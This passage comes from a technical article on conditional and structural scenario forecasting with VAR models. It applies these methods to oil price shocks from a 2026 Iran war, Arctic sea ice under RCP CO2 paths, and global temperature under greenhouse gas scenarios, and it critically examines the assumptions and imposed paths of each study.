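Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018; journal version 2021) turned this reasoning into a general method in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*. An SVAR, or structural VAR, is a VAR with enough causal assumptions to recover structural shocks. A structural scenario specifies a path for one or more variables and the driving shocks that may depart from their usual distribution to produce it. All other shocks keep their usual distribution, so they average zero but still add uncertainty.

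As before, write the future as Y = m + Bε, where m is the unconditional forecast and B holds the effect of each shock on each future value. The path requires R Y = r. Let B_d contain only the columns of B that belong to the driving shocks. The smallest driving shocks that produce the path on average are

ε_d* = (R B_d)′ (R B_d B_d′ R′)⁻¹ (r − R m)

This is the formula for ordinary conditioning with B_d in place of B. If every shock is a driving shock, the two formulas are identical. Ordinary conditioning therefore assumes that all the structural shocks may generate the path. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* describes this as the most common approach in the literature.

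Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors applied the method to a path that the US Federal Reserve might have considered at the end of 2019, in which its policy rate falls from between 1.5% and 1.75% to 1% and stays there for two years. In the ordinary conditional forecast, output and inflation are lower than in the unconditional forecast, because most past cuts were responses to a weak economy. If only monetary policy shocks may produce the path, both are higher than in the unconditional forecast. If every shock except monetary policy may produce it, both are even lower than in the ordinary conditional forecast. The same interest rate path therefore leads to a mild boom or a slump, depending on why the Federal Reserve follows it.

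The boom depends on assumptions about what a monetary policy shock is. The three economists assumed, among other things, that such a shock raises the interest rate and lowers output and inflation at first. They also assumed that it was the largest contributor to the unexpected movement in the policy rate in the last quarter of 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened policy sharply. Different assumptions could change this forecast but would not change the ordinary conditional forecast.

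A driving shock can also be used to meet a condition that spans several years. In another exercise, inflation had to average enough over five years to make up for earlier shortfalls from the 2% target, and only policy shocks could bring this about. The model determined the timing, and the condition affected interest rates even in the first year. The policy rate first fell to about 1.3% and then climbed to 4% in 2023, while inflation peaked at 2.9% in the middle of that year.

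The cause of a recession also affects how other variables respond. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues imposed the path of GDP and unemployment from a Federal Reserve stress test, once using only a financial shock and once using every shock except the financial one. The financial recession did much more damage to share prices and bank profits, although GDP and unemployment were the same by construction. The oil price moved in opposite directions in the two cases.

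### Measuring how unusual a scenario is

A VAR describes how variables have responded to shocks of ordinary size. If a scenario needs very large shocks, those responses may no longer hold, for instance because people change their behaviour when policy changes drastically. Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors therefore measure a scenario's plausibility by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shocks it requires from their usual distribution. If the required shocks have mean μ and covariance Σ, and there are d of them, the divergence is

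KL = ½ [μ′μ + trace(Σ) − d − ln det(Σ)]

If only the means change, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared mean shocks, and √(2 KL) equals the implausibility index of Doan and colleagues. In every case, √(2 KL) is the size, in standard deviations, of a single shock with the same divergence. Cutting x from 10 to 8 by ordinary conditioning gives a divergence of 2, equivalent to a single shock of 2 standard deviations.

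The divergence also measures changes in spread, so it is infinite for hard constraints, however close the path is to the model's own forecast. Climate scenarios usually give one number per year, so forecasters have to add some spread to the path to get a useful value. They often keep the model's own variance.

Because a divergence of, say, 10 means little to most readers, Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors translate it into the bias of a coin:

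q = ½ [1 + √(1 − exp(−2 KL/d))]

A q of 0.5 means that the required shocks look ordinary, and a q near 1 means that they look nothing like the usual ones. For the Federal Reserve's cut to 1%, q was 0.83 when policy shocks produced the cut and the path had some spread. It was 1 when the path was exact and there was no uncertainty about the other shocks. The financial recession had a q of 0.86 and the non-financial one 0.68, which fits with most post-war recessions having had little to do with a financial crisis.

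The coin score can make a scenario look more ordinary than it is. Its formula divides by the number of shocks, so one extreme shock among many normal ones hardly affects the score. In the two-variable example, the cut in x scores 0.96 over a one-period horizon. If x then stays at 8 for another 49 periods, which takes no further shocks on average, the score falls to 0.60, even though the cut is no more likely than before. The equivalent single shock is therefore more informative for long climate scenarios.

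### Three explanations for one oil price

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Persian Gulf oil exports pass. *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation* (Kilian, Plante and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the world economy to calculate oil prices for closures of different lengths, assuming a loss of about 20% of world supply. The quarterly price of US crude rises from $60 a barrel to $103 in all three main cases. It then falls if the strait reopens after one quarter, but continues rising to a peak of $132 if the closure lasts two quarters and $167 if it lasts three.

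Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer imposed these scenarios, which they call moderate, adverse and severe, on a VAR with 37 quarterly US variables from 1965 to 2025. The model splits each forecast error into the effects of ten structural shocks, such as demand, financial, monetary policy and oil price shocks, and a remainder specific to that variable. The two economists produced each oil price path in three ways:

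- Any shock may contribute, including the remainder specific to the oil price. This is ordinary conditioning.
- Only the ten structural shocks may contribute.
- Only the oil price shock may contribute, which corresponds to a supply disruption.

| What may produce the path | Oil price shock in the first quarter | Divergence, moderate to severe | Equivalent single shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shock | about 2 s.d. | 6.5 to 11.2 | 3.6 to 4.7 s.d. |
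| Structural shocks | about 3.5 s.d. | 13.1 to 22.7 | 5.1 to 6.7 s.d. |
| Oil price shock | about 6 s.d. | 25.7 to 45.7 | 7.2 to 9.6 s.d. |

The rule s²/p explains most of this pattern. The oil price shock accounts for about 30% of the variance of the model's errors in forecasting the oil price. An oil price shock of 6 standard deviations therefore moves the price by about 6 × √0.3 = 3.3 times its typical forecast error. If every shock can contribute to the same jump, the most likely oil price shock is only 3.3 × √0.3 = 1.8 standard deviations, because the other shocks produce the rest of the jump.

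Under a normal distribution, a shock of at least 6 standard deviations in a given direction has a probability of about one in a billion. Yet all the scenarios score between 0.56 and 0.65 on the coin scale, because the formula spreads the divergence over 940 shocks (47 in each of 20 quarters). The closure did happen, so the tiny probability is mainly evidence that a model with normally distributed shocks is a poor guide to how often such events occur. Kilian and colleagues estimate that a complete halt to Gulf exports would be two to three times as large as the biggest earlier disruptions, in 1973 and 1990. The forecasts therefore assume that responses to smaller shocks scale up in proportion.

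### What happens to growth and inflation

When any shock may contribute to the imposed path, the model attributes expensive oil partly to a boom, combining positive financial, investment and consumer sentiment shocks with the oil price shock. Annual GDP growth at first rises above its unconditional forecast, and inflation peaks 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above its own, depending on the scenario. Expensive oil has usually come with these conditions, but they are a poor description of a blockade, which raises the oil price by restricting supply.

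Excluding the remainders roughly doubles the peak effect on inflation, which reaches 5.7% in the severe scenario. The mix of structural shocks hardly changes, but each shock has to be about twice as large. With or without the remainders, growth peaks at 1 to 2.5 points above the unconditional forecast and drops below it about a year later.

With the oil price shock alone, growth slows instead. It falls at most about one percentage point below the unconditional forecast, and the median forecast reaches a low of 1.3% to 1.5%. Inflation peaks at about 5% in the severe scenario, which is less than with all the structural shocks, because no boom adds to it.

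Median growth stays positive in every case, but the risk of a recession increases. In the adverse and severe scenarios, the probability of a contraction is more than one in four if the oil price shock is the only cause.

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer partly assumed the direction of the initial response to the oil price shock. To identify the shock, they required it to raise consumer prices and lower GDP when it hits. The data then determine the size and duration of these effects. The finding that growth slows is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The finding that the slowdown is moderate depends more on the data.

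A fourth variant, mostly in the appendix, shows how an attribution can fail. It allows only the oil price shock and the variable-specific remainders to depart from normal. Most of the initial price jump then comes from the oil price's own remainder, which has no causal interpretation and little effect on other variables. Inflation rises by only 0.3 to 0.8 points at its peak. The divergence, at 9.1 to 15.6, is lower than with all the structural shocks, so a forecaster choosing by plausibility alone would prefer this variant to one with an economic explanation.

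The same tools show how far a policy response departs from past practice. In the severe scenario, raising the Federal Reserve's policy rate by an extra 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) requires a monetary policy shock of 1.6 standard deviations and lowers inflation by at most 0.12 points. Raising it by an extra 75 basis points requires a shock of nearly 5 standard deviations, larger than any in the sample since 1990.

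Kilian and colleagues also attribute the whole price path to a single cause, gasoline price shocks. Their monthly VAR has five variables, and they assume that the US economy does not affect gasoline prices within the month. They convert each oil price path into a gasoline price path, calculate month by month the gasoline price shocks needed to produce it, and set all other shocks to zero. Closures of one, two and three quarters then add 0.35, 0.79 and 1.47 percentage points to inflation over 2026. The attribution is easier to defend here than in most scenarios because the war was not a response to US demand.

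The price paths were less certain. In *Implications of the Iran war for U.S. inflation*, Kilian, Plante and colleagues later assumed a 15% loss of supply to allow for oil that bypassed the strait. In their scenario of a one-quarter closure and a gradual recovery, the price peaked at $94, stayed above $80 throughout 2026 and added 0.6 points to inflation. Pan (2026) reported in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* that US crude was at about $87 on 2 December and that Gulf exports in November had been above 80% of their pre-war level. That price is close to the revised path, but it can't show which explanation gives the right growth forecast, because they all start from the same oil price.

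### Which forecasts need causal assumptions

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer proved a proposition that sets out what each kind of forecast depends on, given the VAR's coefficients and the covariance matrix of its errors:

- If any shock may contribute, the forecast is the same under every causal interpretation of the errors.
- If only structural shocks may contribute, the forecast depends on how the covariance matrix divides into a part that the variables share and a part specific to each. It does not depend on how the shared part divides into named shocks.
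- If only chosen structural shocks may contribute, the forecast generally depends on which named shocks the forecaster has identified.

The data determine V = B B′, the covariance matrix of the future values, but many different matrices B give the same V. If Q is any rotation matrix, Q Q′ is the identity matrix, so B Q fits the data exactly as well as B but mixes the shocks differently. Ordinary conditioning uses only V, so the rotation does not affect it. A structural scenario uses B_d B_d′, where B_d contains only some of the columns of B, and this product usually changes when the shocks are mixed differently.

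Explaining a conditional forecast requires causal assumptions, even when computing it does not. In the two-variable example, ordinary conditioning gives 4.5 whether driver shocks affect the outcome or outcome shocks affect the driver, but the reason y falls differs between the two cases. The oil study's claim that ordinary conditioning implies a demand boom likewise depends on how the study identifies demand shocks.

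To identify the oil price shock, they added an existing series of surprises about oil supply and assumed that no other structural shock affects it. This assumption determines the oil price shock's effects without identifying the other nine shocks. The forecast based on that shock alone therefore doesn't depend on how the prior weights the remaining interpretations.

A climate forecaster can condition on a CO2 path without a theory of why the errors in the CO2 and temperature equations are correlated, but needs such a theory to forecast the effect of changing CO2 alone. Even then, the forecast gives the effect of a policy only if the estimated relationships stay the same when people change CO2 deliberately.

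## What did the Arctic sea ice model show under three CO2 paths?

In the Arctic model, September sea ice disappears around 2054 if CO2 follows RCP8.5, around 2075 if it follows RCP6.0, and never if it follows RCP2.6. If the model forecasts CO2 itself, the ice disappears around 2060. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel, who call the model the VARCTIC, present it as a compromise between full climate models and purely statistical forecasts, which usually give little insight into mechanisms. They therefore used it to project the ice and to estimate how much the ice's thinning and darkening speed up its decline.

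### Data and specification

The eight monthly series run from 1980 through 2018. Slides that Goulet Coulombe and Göbel prepared in April 2020 list where each one comes from:

| Variable | Source | How the source produces it |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | NOAA | Air samples from a global network |
| Cloud cover | NCEP/NCAR | Weather model combined with observations |
| Precipitation | NOAA | Satellite and gauge estimates |
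| Air temperature | NCEP/NCAR | Weather model combined with observations |
| Sea surface temperature | Met Office Hadley Centre | Ship, buoy and satellite measurements |
| Sea ice extent | US National Snow and Ice Data Center | Satellite measurements |
| Sea ice thickness | PIOMAS | Ice and ocean model combined with observations |
| Albedo | MERRA-2 | Weather model combined with observations |

Sea ice extent is the total area of the grid cells where ice covers more than 15% of the surface, so extent can be zero even when some ice remains.

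The Arctic has far more sea ice in March than in September, and this seasonal swing is much larger than the change from one year to the next. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel remove the swing with monthly dummies, in effect estimating a typical level for each calendar month and subtracting it. Their VAR then forecasts a single ice series with no seasonal pattern, and they shift the result to the September level.

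This treats the decline as equally fast in every month, although September ice has shrunk faster than March ice. As a check, they removed the seasonal pattern with a method that lets it change over time, and they report in the slides that the results stayed the same.

Goulet Coulombe and Göbel kept all the series in levels. Economists often convert trending series into period-to-period changes, because two unrelated trends can look closely connected. But a VAR in changes discards information about how far each variable is from the level that the others imply. In the two-variable example, y moves towards 0.5x, so if x is 10 and y is 4, y still has to rise by 1. The latest changes in x and y don't reveal this gap. A VAR in changes would also turn much of the long-run decline in ice into a constant monthly loss, whereas they wanted the model to explain the trend.

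The model has twelve lags and 776 coefficients but no separate time trend, so the forecast decline has to come from the ice series' own past values and its links with the other seven variables. Because the model uses levels, it could show a relationship between trends that are unrelated, which is a risk here because CO2 rose and ice shrank over the same four decades.

### Is the CO2 series a concentration?

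The CO2 series is a concentration, even though Goulet Coulombe and Göbel call it emissions. NOAA calculates its global monthly mean from air samples taken at marine surface sites and reports it as the share of CO2 molecules in dry air, in parts per million (Lan, Tans and Thoning, 2025, *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*). The series in the slides is on a scale from 340 to 420, which fits a concentration in parts per million.

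The RCPs give CO2 as concentrations, in the same unit as the data used to estimate the VAR. According to *RCP Concentration Calculations and Data*, a page from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), researchers calculated these concentrations by running each path's emissions through MAGICC, a simple carbon cycle and climate model. They set its carbon cycle to the median of a group of more detailed models.

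PIK also notes that one emissions path could lead to a fairly broad range of concentrations, because the carbon cycle's response is uncertain. The Arctic forecasts use one concentration path per scenario, so they leave out this uncertainty.

### The forecast without an imposed path

When the model forecasts every variable, including CO2, September extent reaches zero around 2060, with a 90% credible band from 2052 to 2073. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel call this forecast "business as usual" because it extends the 1980–2018 behaviour of all eight variables.

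The band is lopsided, with 8 years before the central date and 13 after it, as one would expect if the uncertainty about the speed of the decline were symmetric. Reaching zero in September 2060 takes just under 42 years from the end of the data. If the ice shrank 24% faster on average, it would take about 34 years, until 2052, and if it shrank 24% more slowly, it would take about 55 years, until 2073.

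An individual September can differ a lot from the central path. The two economists' model was used for the UPenn (VARCTIC) entry in the *Sea Ice Outlook 2021 June Report* (2021), part of a yearly collection of September ice forecasts. The entry used the same eight variables and twelve lags, with data through April 2021. It forecast a September extent of 4.25 million square kilometres, with a 90% band from 3.52 to 4.98 million. If extent fell steadily from that forecast to zero in 2060, the decline would be about 0.11 million square kilometres a year, so half the band's width equals nearly seven years of decline. The first September without ice could therefore come well before the central path reaches zero.

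The date also depends on the definition of "ice-free". Climate scientists usually call the Arctic practically ice-free when extent drops below 1 million square kilometres, because some ice tends to survive along the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada. At the same steady rate of decline, extent on the central path would fall below that threshold around 2051, about nine years before it reached zero.

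### The three CO2 paths

For the conditional forecasts, Goulet Coulombe and Göbel imposed the CO2 concentrations of the three RCPs and left the other seven variables free.

| CO2 path | September extent reaches zero |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | About 2054 |
| The model's own forecast | About 2060 |
| RCP6.0 | About 2075 |
| RCP2.6 | Never; the ice recovers |

The model's own forecast of CO2 lies between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, and the date when it projects the ice will disappear falls between the dates for those two paths. The model does not include climate policy or energy prices. It forecasts CO2 from recent values of CO2 and the seven Arctic variables, and most of that forecast is a continuation of the past rise in CO2.

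The ice disappears 21 years later under RCP6.0 than under RCP8.5, a gap as long as the whole 90% band of the unconditional forecast. Over the whole period, the ice shrinks more than a third more slowly under RCP6.0.

The date for RCP6.0 is also two years later than the end of the unconditional band, so an ice-free date that late has a low probability in the model when it generates CO2 itself. This is probably because CO2 rose so steadily from 1980 to 2018 that a marked slowdown is improbable in a model estimated on those years. The unconditional band is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in policy could alter the date. Fixing CO2 narrows the band around each scenario only because it removes the uncertainty about CO2.

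Under RCP2.6, CO2 peaks and then declines, so PIK calls this path RCP3-PD, for "peak and decline". The VAR is linear, so a fall in CO2 has the opposite effect of an equal rise. If rising CO2 reduces the ice in the model, falling CO2 must eventually bring it back. The data don't include a sustained fall in CO2, so the recovery depends on this symmetry rather than on observed regrowth.

The recovery also depends on which variables the model includes. When Goulet Coulombe and Göbel estimated a larger VAR with 18 variables, including several measures of incoming and outgoing radiation, the ice stabilised under RCP2.6 instead of recovering. The slides describe the results as unchanged in every robustness check, but this difference matters to anyone asking whether lost ice would return. In both models, some ice remains in September under RCP2.6.

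### Why the forecasts start with a small jump

The conditional forecasts start with a small jump, which Goulet Coulombe and Göbel attribute to a gap between observed CO2 and the scenario values. The RCPs share the same emissions for 2000 to 2005 and then separate. By the end of 2018, each had followed its own assumptions for 13 years and could differ from the CO2 that NOAA measured. The RCP files also contain one value per year, while the model needs monthly values.

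Even a small mismatch between a scenario's starting value and observed CO2 is large compared with monthly growth. Lan and colleagues report that global CO2 rose from 420.59 to 423.03 ppm in the year to September 2025, or about 0.2 ppm a month. A scenario that starts 1 ppm away from the observed value therefore adds or removes about five months of growth in a single step. When the forecast is conditioned on that scenario, the step can also move the other variables at once.

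The jump is an artefact of joining two data sets, so the first few months of each scenario are best ignored. It has much less effect on the date when the ice disappears, because a gap of 2 or 3 ppm is about one year of recent CO2 growth, while the dates under RCP8.5 and RCP6.0 are 21 years apart. A forecaster could avoid the jump by starting from the observed concentration and adding the scenario's yearly changes, but the result would no longer be exactly the standard path.

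### How CO2 shocks affect the ice

The forecasts show how the ice responds to a whole CO2 path. To find out how the effect spreads through the system, Goulet Coulombe and Göbel split the forecast errors into structural shocks. They ordered the variables as follows: CO2, cloud cover, precipitation, air temperature, sea surface temperature, ice extent, ice thickness and albedo. In the month it occurs, a shock to one variable can affect only that variable and those after it in the list.

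In symbols, the errors are u(t) = A⁻¹ε(t), where ε(t) holds the uncorrelated shocks and A⁻¹ has only zeros above its diagonal. In a model with one lag, the effect of a shock after h months is

Φ₁ʰ A⁻¹ e

where e contains the size of the chosen shock and zeros for all the others. The matrix A⁻¹ gives the effect in the first month, and each further multiplication by Φ₁ carries it forward by one month.

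CO2 comes first in the ordering because the two economists consider it the variable least affected by the others. This means assuming that any unexpected change in CO2 is a CO2 shock, and that any change in the ice that accompanies it in the same month is an effect of CO2. The first causal account of the two-variable example rests on the same assumption, with driver shocks affecting the outcome within the period. The data can't confirm the ordering, although alternative orderings led to the same results, according to the slides.

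Goulet Coulombe and Göbel find that only a CO2 shock has an unusually durable effect on ice extent. The two-variable example suggests that much of this durability comes from the persistence of CO2 itself. A shock of 1 to x permanently raises x by 1 and eventually raises y by 0.5. A shock of 1 to y falls to about 0.11 after ten periods, because y keeps only 80% of its previous value each period. CO2 in the air behaves more like x, and a warm month in the Arctic behaves more like y.

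### Holding thickness and albedo fixed

Two feedbacks can amplify the initial loss of ice. When bright ice melts, the darker water below absorbs more sunlight and warms, which melts more ice. Thinner ice also melts away more easily in the following summers. The model uses albedo to represent the first feedback and ice thickness to represent the second.

Goulet Coulombe and Göbel measured the feedbacks through albedo and ice thickness by recalculating the effect of each shock while preventing one or both variables from responding. Together, the feedbacks can double the cumulative effect of a CO2 shock on ice extent, and thickness contributes much more than albedo.

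For an air temperature shock, albedo matters more. Five months after the shock, the effect on ice extent is about −0.03 when all the variables can respond, but about −0.005 when albedo cannot. So the effect of a warm month would fade quickly if the surface didn't darken. One plausible explanation for the contrast is that albedo immediately affects how much sunlight the surface absorbs, while thickness carries the effects of past melting from one year to the next, which gives it more time to amplify a lasting rise in CO2.

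The two economists then applied the same idea to the long-run scenarios, imposing a CO2 path as before but also stopping albedo and thickness from falling any further. In the notation for conditional forecasts, this adds the future values of both variables to the restrictions R Y = r. The gap between this forecast and the ordinary one for the same CO2 path measures how much the additional thinning and darkening speed up the decline in sea ice.

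In the April 2020 slides, fixing both variables delayed the fall below 1 million square kilometres by about ten years under both RCP8.5 and RCP6.0. The final paper reports a larger effect for RCP6.0, where the date of zero ice could move from the central date of 2075 into the next century, a delay of at least 25 years.

A longer delay under RCP6.0 makes sense because the same reduction in yearly ice loss delays the date more when the ice is shrinking slowly. If fixing the feedbacks moves the RCP8.5 date from 2054 to 2064, the same reduction in average yearly loss would move the RCP6.0 date from 2075 to about 2106. So fixing the feedbacks could slow the decline by a similar amount in both scenarios, even though the delays are very different.

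It is uncertain how much longer the ice would last without the feedbacks. The slides conclude that the feedbacks make the ice disappear "at least 20 years" earlier, but this is twice the delay they give for either scenario. The finding that the ice lasts longer without the feedbacks is more secure than any particular number of years.

The fixed-feedback forecasts stop at 1 million square kilometres. Thickness and albedo are properties of the ice, so holding them at recent levels makes less and less sense as the ice disappears. Near zero extent, the forecast would describe a nearly open ocean that still had the average ice thickness and brightness of the 2010s. A linear model does not rule out this contradiction, and its forecasts would continue past zero to negative amounts of ice.

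Goulet Coulombe and Göbel call the exercise a thought experiment, and no policy could carry it out. It also measures the physical feedbacks imperfectly, because thickness may partly reflect influences that the model leaves out, such as winds that push old ice out of the Arctic. If so, holding thickness fixed also removes some of their effect, and the result overstates how much of the decline comes from thinning.

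The thickness and albedo series both come from physical models that researchers combine with observations, although the slides describe the VAR as estimated "directly on the observational record". Satellites recorded ice extent throughout the period, but direct measurements of thickness were sparse for much of it. The finding that thickness matters more than albedo may therefore partly reflect how those physical models represent the ice.

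## What did the global temperature model show under high and low greenhouse gas paths?

Phella and colleagues forecast that global temperature will reach almost 3°C by 2050 if greenhouse gases follow a high path, and stay below 2°C if they follow a low one. Their model uses a much longer record than the Arctic model (174 years rather than 39) and forecasts a shorter period (27 years rather than 42). But some of the gas values they imposed don't match their scenario labels, and the low-path forecast begins with a jump in temperature that probably comes from the method rather than the climate.

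### Data and model

The eight annual series run from 1850 to 2023:

- Global temperature
- Concentrations of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide (N2O), as three separate series
- The combined radiative forcing of the well-mixed greenhouse gases, which stay in the air long enough to spread around the globe
- Forcing from natural aerosols (small particles in the air), and a separate series for other aerosols
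- The number of sunspots, as a measure of the sun's output

The temperature series measures temperature as the difference from a base period that the paper does not name. Phella and her co-authors compare their results with the Paris Agreement's target of 1.5°C, so 3°C presumably means 3°C above pre-industrial levels.

The gas data come mostly from Meinshausen, Nicholls and colleagues (2020), in *The shared socio-economic pathway (SSP) greenhouse gas concentrations and their extensions*. This data set combines measurements up to 2014 with a separate path for each scenario from 2015. Its compilers calculated the paths by running each scenario's emissions through MAGICC, the simple climate model that also produced the RCP concentrations. For 2015 to 2023, Phella and colleagues used NOAA measurements instead of scenario values.

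The model uses four lags as a compromise, because gases affect temperature slowly but each extra lag adds 64 coefficients. Other lag lengths gave similar results. The forecast bands cover 68% of simulated futures, so they are narrower than the Arctic study's 90% bands would be for the same forecast.

### Which gas paths did they impose?

The paper describes the limits on methane in two different ways. In the main text, Phella and colleagues write that CO2 and methane can each vary within a range while N2O follows a fixed path. Their appendix, which they say gives the exact values, has a range only for CO2 and a single methane value for each year, so the forecasts probably used a fixed methane path.

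The low path matches its labels well. Its CO2 range in 2050 runs from 437 ppm (SSP1-1.9) to 469 ppm (SSP1-2.6), within 0.3 ppm of the published concentrations. The high path does not match:

| Value imposed for 2050 | Scenario label | Published value for that scenario | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, lower limit: 477.8 ppm | SSP4-6.0 | 515.6 ppm | RCP6.0, about 478 ppm |
| CO2, upper limit: 549.0 ppm | SSP5-8.5 | 562.8 ppm | SSP5-3.4-OS, 549.3 ppm |
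| Methane: 2,114.7 ppb | SSP5-8.5 | 2,446.5 ppb | SSP5-3.4-OS, 2,125.1 ppb |
| N2O: 356.5 ppb | SSP5-8.5 | 358.2 ppb | SSP5-3.4-OS, 356.3 ppb |

SSP5-3.4-OS is an "overshoot" scenario that, according to Meinshausen and colleagues, follows SSP5-8.5 at first and then cuts emissions faster than any other SSP path. The imposed values have the same shape. Methane peaks at 2,277 ppb in 2043, and yearly CO2 growth slows from 5.6 ppm in 2041 to 3.9 ppm in 2050. So the path meant to represent little or no mitigation seems to include steep cuts in its last decade. The cuts come so late that they may not change the 2050 temperature much.

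The lower CO2 limit appears to come from the older RCP set. The IPCC's *Annex II Climate System Scenario Tables* give RCP6.0 a CO2 forcing of 2.90 watts per square metre in 2050, based on the formula 5.35 × ln(C/278), where C is the concentration in ppm. Solving for C gives 478 ppm. The same calculation gives 429 ppm for 2030 and 450 ppm for 2040, close to the imposed limits of 429.0 and 450.9.

This lower limit is so low that the "high" and "low" CO2 ranges overlap until 2045. For example, a concentration of 462 ppm in 2044 is in both ranges. With the published SSP4-6.0 concentrations, the high range would already have been entirely above the low one in 2025.

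### Results for the two paths

On the high path, the conditional forecast of temperature stays close to the unconditional one, and both approach 3°C in 2050. The 68% band for the difference between them includes zero. Phella and colleagues conclude that the unconditional forecast amounts to business as usual.

This agreement partly results from the wide CO2 range. CO2 grew by an average of 2.5 ppm a year from 2014 to 2023, according to *Reporting on the State of the Climate in 2023*, a summary from NOAA's data centres (NCEI). Another 27 years at that pace would take CO2 from 419 to about 487 ppm, which is inside the high range. The high path may therefore hardly restrict CO2, in which case most of its effect comes from methane and N2O.

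Reaching almost 3°C by 2050 would also require much faster warming than in recent decades. The world was roughly 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2023, so the temperature would have to rise by about 0.55°C per decade. NCEI puts the rate since 1981 at more than twice the 0.08 to 0.09°C per decade since 1880, which makes it roughly 0.2°C per decade. The forecast is at the warm end of what physical models project.

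On the low path, temperature stays fairly stable, below 2°C and close to 1.5°C. The CO2 range is below the 487 ppm that recent growth would produce, so most simulated futures probably stay near the top of that range. The low forecast is therefore closer to SSP1-2.6 for CO2 and to SSP1-1.9 for the other two gases.

The low-path forecast does not drop below the unconditional forecast until around 2040, and the 68% band for the difference excludes zero from about 2047 (2048 elsewhere in the paper). A wider band would give a later date, so 2047 is not the year when lower gas concentrations begin to affect temperature.

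Phella and colleagues conclude that temperature would take more than 20 years to level off even under ambitious cuts, but they also describe the low-path forecast as relatively stable from the start. The 20 years seem to be how long the low-path and unconditional forecasts take to separate, rather than how long temperature keeps rising.

### Starting the low path in 2016

Phella and colleagues also started the low path in 2016 to see what earlier action would have achieved. The low-path forecast then falls below the unconditional one about five years earlier than with the later start, and the 68% band excludes zero from around 2043. Because starting eight years earlier brought the drop forward by only about five years, they suggest that the benefits of earlier cuts are less than proportional to the head start.

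A simpler explanation is that the experiment contains almost no early cut in CO2. For 2025, the low path allows 426.3 to 427.5 ppm. NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) gives a measured concentration of 425.6 ppm for that year, so real CO2 was about as low as in the scenario that supposedly began in 2016. The other gases did differ. Measured methane was 1,936 ppb, compared with 1,866 ppb on the low path, and measured N2O was 338.9 ppb, compared with 335.2 ppb. The experiment can show what the model forecasts for a different mix of gases, but not what eight extra years of low CO2 would have done.

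The unconditional forecast in this exercise also starts in 2016, before several very warm years. Some of the change in dates may come from this different starting point.

### Why does temperature jump in the first year?

When the low path starts in 2024, the conditional temperature forecast is at first higher than the unconditional one. Phella and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the last observed gas values and the scenario's "significantly lower" first-year values. They advise readers to disregard the jump and focus on how temperature develops afterwards.

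The gas values fit this explanation only in part. The measured CO2 level for 2023 comes from *State of the Climate in 2023* (2024), and IT-Online reported NOAA's figures for the other two gases:

| Gas | Measured, 2023 | Low path, 2024 | High path, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 (ppm) | 419.3 | 424.2–424.9 | 417.2–428.3 |
| Methane (ppb) | 1,922.6 | 1,875.3 | 1,942.5 |
| N2O (ppb) | 336.7 | 334.7 | 335.6 |

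On the low path, methane and N2O fall but CO2 rises by about 5 ppm, nearly twice its growth in 2023. N2O has been rising by about 1.1 ppb a year, so a sudden fall of 2 ppb is far outside recent experience. N2O on this path does not return to its 2023 level until 2028.

The effects of these changes on the Earth's energy balance roughly cancel out. Under NOAA's formulas, the combined forcing of the three gases on the low path is about 3.12 watts per square metre in 2024, compared with 3.07 in 2023. The measured gases produced 3.13 in 2024. Total forcing therefore does not fall in the first year of the low path, and a physical model would be unlikely to forecast a jump in temperature in either direction.

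A VAR can still forecast an unusually warm year, because it uses the gaps between the assumed gas levels and its own gas forecasts to estimate its other forecast errors in the same year, including the error for temperature. The warm forecast may arise because unexpectedly low methane or N2O coincided with warm years in the past, or because CO2 is unexpectedly high. NOAA attributes year-to-year variation in CO2 growth mainly to how much carbon the land absorbs, which often depends on El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. El Niño also raises global temperature, so a VAR given an unusually large rise in CO2 may forecast an unusually warm year. The paper does not report the error correlations that would show which gas matters more.

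Ignoring the first year does not remove the problem, because each year's forecast depends on the previous four, so a temperature that starts too high also raises later forecasts. The low-path forecast would then take longer to fall below the unconditional one, and the paper's warning about long lags between cuts and their effects relies on that delay. Starting the path from the measured concentrations, as in the remedy for the Arctic model's jump, would show how much of the delay remains.

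### Greenhouse forcing as a separate variable

The VAR forecasts the total forcing of well-mixed greenhouse gases as a separate variable, although the imposed gas concentrations nearly determine it. In 2023, CO2, methane and N2O accounted for 3.07 of the 3.49 watts per square metre in NOAA's index, or 88%. The rest came from industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), whose total contribution has changed very little over the past decade.

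Given concentrations of the three gases, their forcing follows from standard formulas. For CO2, the main term is proportional to the logarithm of the concentration, with small adjustments. The formulas for methane and N2O use square roots, because each extra unit of these gases also adds less forcing than the one before. Applied to the imposed values, they give:

| | Combined forcing of the three gases (watts per square metre) |
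|---|---|
| Measured, 2023 | 3.07 |
| Low path, 2050 | 3.14 to 3.54 |
| High path, 2050 | 3.95 to 4.76 |

The VAR does not contain these formulas. It forecasts total forcing from past values of all eight variables and from correlations among their errors, so its forecast can be inconsistent with the imposed gas paths. A forecaster could prevent this by calculating the forcing first and imposing it along with the gas paths.

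Phella and colleagues call it "striking" that total forcing on the low path is clearly below its unconditional forecast well before 2035, and suggest that this could bring further benefits after 2050. But lower forcing mostly follows directly from imposing lower gas concentrations, so it is not separate evidence that the climate responds.

Including total forcing may help because the series already reflects the shrinking effect of each extra ppm of CO2, which a linear equation with CO2 in ppm can't represent. An extra ppm adds about a third less forcing at 420 ppm than at 280 ppm, and about half as much at 549 ppm as at 280 ppm. But the forcing series moves almost in step with the three gases, so the data contain little information about how to divide the effect on temperature among the four variables. The prior then has more influence on that split, which matters when a scenario moves CO2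 in one direction and methane in the other.

### Sunspots inside the system

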